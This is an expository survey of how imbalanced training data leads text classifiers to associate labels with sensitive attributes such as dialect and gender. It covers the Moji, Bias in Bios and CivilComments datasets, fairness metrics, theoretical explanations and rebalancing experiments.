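# Imbalanced training data and the association text classifiers learn between labels and sensitive attributes

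## The imbalance, the datasets and the error rates used to measure its effect

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to flag abusive comments, and recruiters can use them to sort online biographies by occupation. Developers train them on example texts, each paired with its correct category, called the target label. The texts also contain signs of sensitive attributes, such as the author's dialect or the gender of the person described, which should not affect the classification. When most of one group's training texts fall under one label, a classifier tends to use signs of the group as evidence for that label, and then makes more mistakes on texts that break the pattern. Most of the standard datasets and measures for studying this problem date from 2016 to 2020.

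An invented set of 1,000 tweets illustrates the pattern. Half are happy and half are sad. Half of the 1,000 tweets are in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation that millions of people in the United States speak, and the other half are in Standard American English (SAE).

| | AAE | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sad | 100 | 400 | 500 |
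| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Although the table's totals are balanced, 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE and 80% of the sad ones are in SAE. Guessing "happy" for every AAE tweet and "sad" for every SAE tweet would therefore be right for 800 of the 1,000 tweets. With 250 tweets in each cell, the same rule would be right only half the time.

### Three kinds of imbalance

Class imbalance means that some labels are more frequent than others. Group imbalance means that some groups supply more texts than others, whatever the label. Class-conditional group imbalance means that a group's share of the texts differs from label to label. Some papers call this last type "stereotyping", and here it is shortened to "skew". Each type of imbalance can occur without the others, as these variants of the table show.

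| Mix of 1,000 tweets | Happy AAE | Happy SAE | Sad AAE | Sad SAE | Happy share, AAE | Happy share, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Group imbalance only | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| Class and group imbalance, no skew | 126 | 574 | 54 | 246 | 70% | 70% |
| Skew only | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 20% |
| All three | 810 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 99% | 50% |

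Dialect carries information about mood if the last two columns differ, but not if they match, no matter how uneven the totals are.

Two of these rows are real experimental settings, scaled to 1,000 tweets. *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) keeps the natural 70% share of positive tweets in its Twitter data and sets the ratio of Black to white authors at 18 to 82 within each label, following US census estimates. That gives the third row, with two imbalances and no skew. The paper also builds a setting with 90% positive tweets, in which Black authors wrote 90% of the positive tweets and 10% of the negative ones. In that setting, shown in the bottom row, only 10 tweets in 1,000 are both sad and in AAE, which leaves very few examples for a classifier to learn from or for a tester who samples at the same rates to measure errors on.

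### Where skew comes from

Some imbalances in training data accurately reflect imbalances in society. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, give the example of a classifier that reads CVs to predict who is fit to manage. Its training data may contain equal numbers of managers and non-managers but still include too few women among the managers because of existing social biases.

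Skew can also enter while people build the dataset. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists three possible sources for classifiers of abusive comments: the demographics of people online, the labellers' biases, and the way the builders choose items to label. The last can skew a dataset without any prejudice. For example, a collector who happened to gather AAE tweets on a holiday weekend and SAE tweets on Monday mornings would end up with something like the 400/100/100/400 table.

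Labelling errors can create a skew that the data did not have. Suppose a dataset has 500 tweets in each dialect, with 100 truly abusive ones in each. If annotators wrongly mark 50 harmless AAE tweets as abusive, AAE makes up 60% of the "abusive" label and 47% of the "harmless" one. Nobody could tell from the counts that mistakes caused the difference. A classifier that reproduced the annotators' mistakes exactly would also show no errors on a test set they had labelled, because every error rate defined below depends on the test set's labels. Borkan and colleagues say that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not hold in every use, so they tested on artificial sentences with labels known by construction as well as on comments that many people had rated.

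### Three datasets

The running example is a small version of a real one. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started with tweets posted in 2013 that carried a location in the United States. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and gave each author the average racial make-up of the places they had tweeted from. After they filtered out retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users remained. They then used a statistical model to learn which vocabulary goes with which kind of neighbourhood and to estimate how closely each tweet's wording matched each demographic category. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore be classed as not AAE if its wording fits another category better. They stress that not all African Americans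 speak AAE and that not all its speakers are African American. Later papers often call this label "race", although it describes how a tweet is written.

Elazar and Goldberg turned the DIAL corpus into a sentiment task. They kept tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%, used emojis to label them positive or negative, and discarded tweets with both kinds. They then deleted the emojis so that a classifier would have to rely on the words. This gave 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, balanced by label and dialect group. They also made a version with an 80/20 dialect split within each label, because they considered evenly mixed data unrealistic. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) kept 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and for each dialect, and varied only the dialect split within each sentiment, from 50/50 to 80/20.

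The skewed version is usually called Moji. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, describe a form with 100,000 training tweets: 40% happy AAE, 10% happy SAE, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad SAE. The 8,000 development tweets and 8,000 test tweets are divided equally among the four groups. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) point out in *Balancing out Bias* that giving the two dialects equal weight overall changes nothing on Moji, because each already makes up half of the training tweets. The experimenters chose the 80/20 split, so Moji is good for isolating the effect of skew but useless for estimating how much skew real collections have.

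The imbalance in *Bias in Bios* was already present in the biographies collected for it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, such as nurse or surgeon. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 for professor to 1,406 for rapper. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text, without that opening sentence. Gender is binary, inferred from the pronouns, and refers to the person described, who may not have written the biography.

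Han and colleagues tabulate the gender split of the roughly 257,000 training biographies. Women are 90.8% of the nurses, 14.8% of the surgeons and 45.1% of the professors. Across all 28 occupations, women are about 46% of the subjects, so group imbalance is mild, but class imbalance and skew are both severe. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole, so these shares are not labour statistics.

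In CivilComments, by contrast, the sensitive attribute is whether a comment mentions a group, regardless of who wrote it. The comments were posted on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit released nearly 2 million of them, about 450,000 of which are annotated with the identities they mention. The target label is toxicity, which covers comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they might drive someone out of the discussion. Up to ten people rated most comments, and researchers usually convert the ratings into a yes-or-no label.

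Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) merge all identities into one yes-or-no attribute and report counts for the training portion in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

| | No identity mentioned | Identity mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |

Only 11.3% of the comments are toxic, so the classes are strongly imbalanced. The toxic share is 7.9% among comments without an identity mention and 16.4% among those with one. Identity mentions appear in 58% of toxic comments and 38% of the rest. This skew is much milder than Moji's, and most comments are non-toxic with or without an identity mention.

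*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for classifiers that face unfamiliar data, divides the same comments into more groups. It pairs each of eight separate identities with the toxic and non-toxic labels, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Papers use both versions under the same dataset name, but scores on the two are not comparable.

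### Error rates and the gaps between groups

Suppose somebody trains a classifier on the skewed 1,000 tweets and tests it on 1,000 new ones, 250 in each cell. These results are invented.

| True mood and dialect | Predicted happy | Predicted sad | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Happy, SAE | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Sad, AAE | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Sad, SAE | 50 | 200 | 80% |

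Overall accuracy is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of texts with a given label that the classifier labels correctly. For "happy" it is 225/250 = 0.90 in AAE and 200/250 = 0.80 in SAE. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the label that receive it. For "happy" it is 125/250 = 0.50 among sad AAE tweets and 50/250 = 0.20 among sad SAE tweets.

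The TPR gap compares groups for one label. De-Arteaga and colleagues write it, for a group g and a label y, as

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other group, y).

With AAE as g, the gap for "happy" is 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10, and the gap for "sad" is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. Their plain average is −0.10, because the opposite signs partly cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore report the root mean square over all labels, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Here that is √((0.01 + 0.09)/2) ≈ 0.22. Squaring prevents the cancellation and gives larger gaps more weight.

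The summary gives every label the same weight, however few test examples it has. A quarter of the biographies in Bias in Bios are for testing, which makes about 350 rappers, of whom roughly 34 are women. One more mistake on a female rapper changes the TPR for female rappers by 3 percentage points, and that change counts as much in the summary as an equal change for professors, of whom the test set has nearly 30,000.

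#### Three fairness criteria

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two formal definitions of fair treatment that relate to these gaps. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute among texts with the same true label. With two labels, this means equal TPRs and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal TPRs for the label that counts as an advantage, such as getting a loan. Demographic parity, an older definition, ignores the true label and requires each group to receive the positive prediction at the same rate.

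The invented classifier fails all three criteria. With "happy" as the positive label, its true positive rates differ by 0.10, which violates equal opportunity. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and those differ by 0.30. The classifier predicts "happy" for (225 + 125)/500 = 70% of AAE texts and (200 + 50)/500 = 50% of SAE texts, so it misses demographic parity by 0.20. Under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 50/70, or 71%. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats demographic parity as a stricter version of this rule.

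Whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity can depend on which label counts as positive. In comment moderation the positive label is "toxic", and much of the harm falls on people whose harmless comments are removed. Equal opportunity does not limit these false positives, so a system could satisfy it perfectly and still remove one group's harmless comments far more often than another's. Many papers avoid the choice by treating each label in turn as positive. With two labels, the resulting TPR gaps also cover equalized odds, since the TPR for "sad" is one minus the false positive rate for "happy".

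With 28 labels, equal true positive rates (TPRs) for men and women no longer guarantee equalized odds. If a classifier recognises 70% of male and 70% of female surgeons but labels the remaining men "physician" and the remaining women "nurse", the TPR gap for surgeons is zero. Equalized odds in its general form still fails, because the prediction depends on gender among people who are all surgeons.

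#### When the criteria disagree

A classifier that makes no mistakes on tweets with the original 400/100/100/400 mix has a TPR of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it correctly labels 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets happy, so it violates demographic parity by 0.60. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out a perfect classifier when the label and the attribute are correlated.

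A classifier can also satisfy demographic parity while its TPR differs between dialects. On the balanced test set, for example, it could label as happy exactly the 250 truly happy AAE tweets, along with 125 happy and 125 sad SAE tweets. Half the tweets in each dialect would then get the label, but the TPR for "happy" would be 1.0 in AAE and 0.5 in SAE.

A change in the test mix can make an unchanged classifier look better or worse under demographic parity. On a 400/100/100/400 test set, the classifier in the prediction table, with the same four rates of correct answers, would predict "happy" for 82% of AAE tweets and 32% of SAE tweets. Its parity gap would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 and its overall accuracy from 75% to 81%, but its TPR gaps would not change. This is a good reason to prefer TPR gaps in studies of skew, where the mix varies. The argument assumes that the labels are trustworthy.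 If annotators produced the skew by mislabelling, equalized odds measures how closely the classifier reproduces their mistakes. Subramanian and colleagues observe that no classifier can satisfy all the proposed fairness measures at once, and that researchers often pick one to suit the application.

#### Worst-group accuracy, and scores without a cut-off

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute, is another way to summarize the same table. In the invented results it is the 50% for sad AAE tweets, against an average of 75%. *WILDS* treats a high worst-group accuracy relative to the average as a sign that the classifier does not link identities with toxicity. A low one is weaker evidence that the classifier does link them, since a cell can also do badly because its texts are hard or because the training set held few of them. Two classifiers with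 the same worst-group accuracy may also differ widely in the other cells.

All these measures need a yes or no for each text, but many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and leave the user to choose a cut-off. A gap measured at one cut-off can shrink or grow at another. Borkan and colleagues therefore work with the scores directly. They use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To detect false alarms on comments that mention a group, they compute the AUC only on toxic comments that do not mention the group and harmless comments that do. Suppose the toxic comments score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the harmless ones 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A value well below 1 means that many cut-offs will flag harmless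 comments that mention the group while missing toxic comments that do not. To detect missed abuse, they compute the AUC on toxic comments that mention the group and harmless ones that do not.

A classifier can also score all of one group's comments slightly higher without ranking any non-toxic comment above a toxic one, in which case the AUC does not change. Borkan and colleagues define the average equality gap to measure this shift. For toxic comments, the gap is ½ minus the probability that a comment from outside the group scores higher than one from inside it. It is 0 when neither tends to score higher and 0.5 when the group's comments always score higher.

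## Theory: why ordinary training turns the imbalance into an association

Ordinary training produces gaps like those in the invented prediction table because it lowers the average loss over the training set. The usual loss for one text is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the average is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the actual frequencies in the training data. If 80% of the AAE tweets are happy, a classifier whose only input is a tweet's dialect minimises its average loss by giving every AAE tweet an 80% chance of being happy.

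### The log-odds of a label

Bayes' rule shows how the dialect combines with the rest of the tweet. Let a stand for the dialect and x for the content, meaning everything else in the text that bears on mood. The odds of "happy" are its probability divided by the probability of "sad". Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is a sum:

ln [P(happy | x, a) / P(sad | x, a)] = ln [P(happy) / P(sad)] + ln [p(x | happy) / p(x | sad)] + ln [P(a | happy) / P(a | sad)].

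The terms on the right are the prior, the evidence from content and the evidence from the attribute. The classifier predicts "happy" when their sum is above zero. This form assumes that content and dialect are independent within each label, so happy tweets have the same range of content in both dialects. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) breaks a classifier's probabilities into the same parts without that assumption, by letting the attribute term vary with the content.

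In the 400/100/100/400 table, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in AAE. The attribute term is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, for an AAE tweet and −1.39 for an SAE tweet. Dialect alone therefore multiplies the odds of "happy" by four for AAE tweets and divides them by four for SAE tweets. Class imbalance changes only the prior, which is the same for both dialects. Group imbalance without skew gives an attribute term of zero, because the group's share is the same under both labels. For example, if 18% of authors are Black under each label, the term is ln(0.18/0.18) = 0.

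The same sum gives a rough idea of how strong the skew is in real datasets. In Bias in Bios, the attribute term calculated from the gender shares adds 1.81 to the log-odds of "nurse" over "surgeon" for a woman, and 2.23 to the log-odds of "surgeon" over "nurse" for a man. In CivilComments, an identity mention adds only 0.43 to the log-odds of "toxic", while the prior subtracts 2.06. This fits how Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments, as having class imbalance and attribute imbalance but not spurious correlation. They use that last term for an attribute that strongly predicts the label in training but not in testing.

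### A worked example

Suppose that a single number sums up a tweet's content, and that it follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones. The evidence from content is then

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x.

The log-odds that a tweet is happy are 2x + 1.39 if it is in AAE and 2x − 1.39 if it is in SAE. The classifier calls a tweet happy when its log-odds are above zero, which means x above −0.69 for AAE and above +0.69 for SAE. Without dialect as an input, the cut-off would be 0 for all tweets. The classifier misclassifies a happy AAE tweet only if the tweet's x is more than 1.69 below the average for happy tweets, which happens 5% of the time. It misclassifies a happy SAE tweet if x is more than 0.31 below that average, which happens 38% of the time.

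| Share labelled correctly | Content and dialect | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE, sad SAE | 95% | 84% |
| Happy SAE, sad AAE | 62% | 84% |
| All tweets, 80/20 mix as in training | 89% | 84% |
| All tweets, balanced mix | 79% | 84% |
| All tweets, reversed 20/80 mix | 69% | 84% |

The true positive rate for "happy" is 95% in African American English (AAE) and 62% in Standard American English (SAE), and the 33-point gap comes from the skew alone. The classifier gives a tweet with content x = 0.3 an 88% chance of being happy if it is in AAE and a 31% chance if it is in SAE. Using the dialect raises overall accuracy when more than about 66% of the test tweets fit the training pattern, and lowers it when fewer do.

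The gap widens as the content reveals less about the label. If the two content distributions are centred on +0.5 and −0.5, the cut-offs move out to −1.39 and +1.39 and the TPRs become 97% and 19%. Class imbalance can further reduce recognition for one combination of label and attribute. In the mix with 90% happy tweets and a 90/10 skew, the prior and the attribute term both favour "happy" for AAE tweets, so the best classifier recognises only 12% of sad AAE tweets, compared with 84% of sad SAE tweets.

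These figures assume that the classifier can identify the dialect perfectly from the text. If it is right only 90% of the time, the attribute term shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Dialect labels in Moji are statistical estimates, so perfect identification is an upper limit.

### The objection that the association is accurate

Using dialect to predict sentiment is justified when the test data has the same skew as the training data. AAE tweets in the training data are happier on average, so dialect is useful information. In the example, no classifier can exceed 89% accuracy on such test data, and ignoring dialect lowers accuracy by five points.

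But the gain lasts only while the mix stays the same, and a mix of this kind changes easily. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with praise. A different group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for relying on features whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data. They planted artificial cues in three text datasets in three ways, giving nine cases. In every case, ordinary training was 2 to 12 points more accurate when the cue kept its link to the label, and 7 to 58 points less accurate when they reversed that link.

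They also tested the gender skew in Bias in Bios, using pairs of occupations and fully reversing the skew at test time. Ordinary training averaged 28% accuracy on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58% on the five with the least similar. The worked example predicts lower accuracy for similar occupations, because the content of their biographies provides less evidence for telling them apart. But individual pairs did not always follow this pattern. Accuracy was lower for rapper versus psychologist (40%), one of the dissimilar pairs, than for chiropractor versus nurse (42%), one of the similar ones. They trained only the last layer of a small language model and flipped a quarter of the labels, which deliberately weakened the evidence from content.

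This classifier is 11 points more accurate than the content-only classifier on tweets that fit the pattern and 22 points less accurate on tweets that break it. Its average accuracy is higher only because tweets that fit the pattern are four times as common. It misclassifies 38% of happy SAE tweets because most of the SAE tweets it was trained on were sad.

If the skew came from the collector's schedule or from labelling mistakes, the association does not hold outside the dataset. If the skew is real and lasting, there is no reason to drop the attribute for the sake of accuracy. The reason to drop it is then a judgement that a person's gender or dialect should not count against them, and dropping it can reduce accuracy, as enforcing demographic parity does.

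In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if all combinations of label and attribute should count equally, the best classifier is the ordinarily trained one with ln P(y, a) subtracted from the score for each label y, where P(y, a) is the combination's share of the training data. For an AAE tweet, this subtracts ln 0.4 from the score for "happy" and ln 0.1 from the score for "sad", a difference of ln 4. The proof assumes that every text has one attribute value and that the input reveals it. Reweighting the training examples is another way to remove the same term.

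### Gradient descent learns easy features first

The log-odds formula describes the classifier with the lowest possible loss, but training may not reach that classifier. Neural networks start from random weights, and gradient descent changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. Some features take far fewer steps to learn than others.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used artificial data to show how strong this preference can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the labels. In one dataset, every input had 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One coordinate needed a single cut. The other 49 needed four, because their positive and negative examples lay in five alternating bands. Shuffling the simple coordinate among the examples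 reduced the trained networks' performance to chance, but shuffling the other 49 did not change it.

The networks relied on only the simple coordinate even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the other coordinates still predicted the label perfectly. The same pattern appeared with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. The paper proves the effect for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more rigorous definition and proof for such networks.

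A network with this bias could give dialect more weight than the log-odds formula does. At the extreme, it would ignore the content, label 80% of the skewed tweets correctly and mislabel every tweet that breaks the pattern. This assumes that dialect is the simpler feature, which the theory does not establish. A word like "love" may be just as easy to learn as a dialect marker.

#### Why the shortcut wins

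*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes the mechanism in one case. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a small share λ of examples. The paper proves that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first. By the time the network would have learned the real rule from data without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't.

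At first, the weights for both features grow by a constant factor per step, but those for the shortcut start out much larger. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they barely change the weights and the model nearly stops learning the real rule.

The proof requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Moji is far from this, since 20% of its tweets are exceptions. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations, in which the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut, in separate groups of neurons. They also analyse a simplified model with one neuron. Before that neuron has learned the real rule, the shortcut's contribution to its score settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 20% exceptions this is ln 4, which matches Bayes' rule. The real rule then grows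 at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.44 with 20% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the real rule grows about five times more slowly under the more extreme skew.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the first stage of training. Let α be the share of examples whose attribute fits the label, and let βs and βc be the strengths of the attribute and content signals. If

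βs(2α − 1) > βc,

then for some initial period the network's expected output is right for every example that fits the pattern and wrong for every exception. With an 80/20 skew, the attribute signal must be at least 1.67 times as strong as the content signal. With a balanced mix the condition can never hold. The proof covers a regime in which the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights, and it leaves the two strengths as unknown quantities, so it cannot say whether a given text dataset meets the condition.

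#### What early errors reveal

If a network does start out by following the attribute, its early mistakes should be mostly exceptions. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many. When a share ρ of examples fits the pattern and the network's guess differs from the attribute in a share ε of cases, the exceptions make up

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

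of the errors. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is 72%, although exceptions are only 5% of the data. With an 80/20 skew and the same ε it is 92%.

The formula assumes simplicity bias, so it does not provide evidence for that bias. Even the best classifier in the worked example, which uses all the content, makes 68% of its errors on exceptions, so a concentration of errors there does not distinguish the two explanations. A performance gap between groups also does not prove that a classifier has learned to associate group with label. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that gaps can appear on balanced data with no obvious shortcut because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

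#### More data

A larger training set helps against simplicity bias but does not necessarily remove the association. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, plus the number of examples times the average bits needed for each label given that rule. As the dataset grows, the shortest description therefore shifts from using a simple rule to using a more accurate one.

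The tweets from the worked example illustrate what this implies for an 80/20 skew. The description lengths of the rules are invented, and the bits per label are calculated from the example's distributions.

| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect only | 100 | 0.72 |
| Content only | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Content and dialect | 1,100 | 0.39 |

The dialect-only rule gives the shortest total up to about 3,000 tweets, and the combined rule does beyond that. The content-only rule is never the shortest, because adding a short dialect rule to it starts to reduce the total before 800 tweets.

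Marty and colleagues describe a window of dataset sizes in which the learner selects the robust rule. This window exists only if the extra cue is hard to learn, like the watermarks in their experiments, which a network had to memorise one by one. They found that networks followed the predicted sequence on altered images of handwritten digits, but they did not test text.

### Large models can memorise the exceptions

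Many modern networks are large enough to label every training example correctly, including the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that a network can do this without learning the content, by using the attribute for most examples and memorising the rest from their incidental details.

Researchers trained image classifiers of different sizes and gave extra weight to rare combinations of label and attribute. On photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is correlated with being female, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The largest networks had no training errors and a lower average test error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. Without the extra weights, worst-group error was high at every size.

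Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. With 1,000 tweets, a dialect-only rule leaves 200 exceptions to memorise at an 80/20 skew and 100 at 90/10. A content-only rule like the one in the worked example leaves 159 either way, so the content rule requires less memorising at 80/20 and the dialect rule requires less at 90/10. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples were consistent with this explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst group only if the skew was strong and the attribute was easier to read than the content. With balanced groups, larger models did better.

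Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that can use a large number of pure noise features to memorise. Its worst-group error is at least two thirds if at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception, there are at least 100 exceptions, and the attribute is almost free of noise. These conditions imply more than 200,000 training examples and a skew far beyond that of Moji or Bias in Bios. The theorem shows that memorisation can cause the harm, but not how much it contributes in a typical text classifier.

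More recent work has looked for where networks store memorised examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces them to a small share of neurons. Disturbing those neurons sharply lowers accuracy on minority examples but hardly affects accuracy on the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) finds that switching off the neurons most critical to a minority example improves worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. Both results are compatible with simplicity bias, since a network can learn the attribute early and memorise the exceptions afterwards.

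### Coincidences in rare classes

A training set can also contain an association that is absent from the population it came from. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a rare class with n examples and a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present half the time. The probability that all n examples share the same value is 2^(1−n), which is 100% for one example, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. But text has many features, and among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would have the same value in all ten examples by chance.

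Examples of the common class can expose the coincidence, because about half of them will have the feature and half will not. Hackstein and Bender argue that the benefit of adding them shrinks as the imbalance grows and begins to disrupt training. In a test on medical images with 100 rare-class examples and a deliberate 90/10 skew, accuracy averaged over the groups rose as they added common-class examples, then fell when the common-class examples outnumbered the rare ones 30 to 1.

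The 50% assumption is a poor fit for most words and for many groups. If a training set has ten sad tweets and 18% of authors are Black, whatever the label, all ten will come from white authors 14% of the time, about 70 times as often as the formula gives. Group imbalance and class imbalance can therefore skew a small sample even when the population has no skew and the collector introduces none.

### Content and attribute in real text

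Every result above assumes that inputs divide neatly into content and attribute, but sentences often do not. For example, "bussin", a word of AAE origin for delicious food, indicates both dialect and a happy mood, and no calculation from word counts can assign its weight to either attribute or content.

Eisenstein illustrates the difficulty with a small artificial grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". One setting controls how often pizza appears with praise and sushi with complaints, and a value of 0.6 gives the same 40/10/10/40 mix as the skewed tweets. "Pizza" then predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the opinion expressed. "Delicious" also predicts praise, but because of its meaning. A learner trained only on texts and labels has the same kind of evidence for both words, their correlation with a label.

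Conversely, if the grammar uses "was" and "wasn't" equally often and independently of mood, then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label alone, even though changing either one reverses it. The two-entry rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied has the same structure, so it is plausible that a network learns negation late. Eisenstein concludes that data are very rarely balanced enough to make every individual word uninformative. Deciding which correlations are spurious therefore takes knowledge of the task, such as that changing the actors' names should not change a film review's verdict.

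## Controlled experiments that change the training mix

If Bayes' rule describes what classifiers learn, the gap between groups should grow with the skew and change little with the class ratio. Experimenters can test this by training the same kind of classifier on several mixes of the same texts and scoring every version on one fixed test set. Since only the mix differs, it must be the cause of any difference in error rates larger than the variation between repeated runs. Comparing occupations within an existing dataset cannot isolate the cause this way, because biographies of nurses and surgeons differ in vocabulary as well as in gender split.

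### One parameter for the whole mix

A mix of 28 occupations and two genders has 56 cells, too many to vary one by one. Han and colleagues therefore control the mix with a single number, α:

P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α Q(y, z).

Here P(y, z) is the share of the original training texts with label y and attribute value z, and Q(y, z) is the share in a target mix. P′(y, z) is the share in the new training set, which is filled by drawing texts at random, with replacement, from each combination of label and attribute value. With α = 0 the mix is unchanged, and with α = 1 it matches the target. Values between 1 and 2 overshoot the target and reverse the skew.

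The experiments use two targets for the training mix. Conditional balance splits each label evenly between the groups without changing how common the label is, while joint balance makes every combination of label and group equally common. Under conditional balance, women are 90% of the nurses at α = 0, 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. The two targets are identical on Moji because happy and sad tweets are already equally common.

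Above α = 1, joint balance can remove large cells from the training data, because the formula gives them a negative share, which Han and colleagues set to zero before rescaling the rest. With the training counts of Bias in Bios, this removes every professor by about α = 1.15. At α = 2, it also removes every physician, and all the remaining nurses are men. Professors and physicians make up about 40% of the biographies, and the test set keeps the original frequencies, so a classifier trained on the α = 2 mix cannot reach an accuracy much above 60%, however it treats gender.

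### Results for ordinary training

For the tweets, Han and colleagues trained only a small network on the output of DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets. They report fairness as one minus the root mean square TPR gap, so 100% means no gap. On the usual 80/20 skew, ordinary training reached 72.5% accuracy and 60.8% fairness, a typical gap of 39 points between the dialects. Both figures changed greatly as the AAE share of the happy tweets varied between 20% and 80%. Most of the methods designed to correct for skew gave steady results over the same range.

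The normal-distribution example in the theory section gives a rough check on these numbers. Suppose a classifier could label 76% of tweets correctly from content alone, about the accuracy that the same network reached on rebalanced training data. To produce a 39-point gap, dialect must then shift the log-odds by about 0.92 in either direction, rather than the full 1.39. A classifier that follows Bayes' rule would make that shift if it could identify the dialect 86% of the time. The same shift implies 72% accuracy on the balanced test set, close to the measured figure. Simplicity bias is therefore not needed to explain the result, although a network that identified dialect less well and relied on it more would produce similar numbers.

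Changing the class ratio had much less effect on fairness. Han and colleagues kept an even dialect split within each label and varied the share of happy tweets from 20% to 80%. Fairness stayed between about 82% and 90% for all methods, including ordinary training, which agrees with the log-odds formula. Accuracy fell for most methods because the test set remained half happy and half sad.

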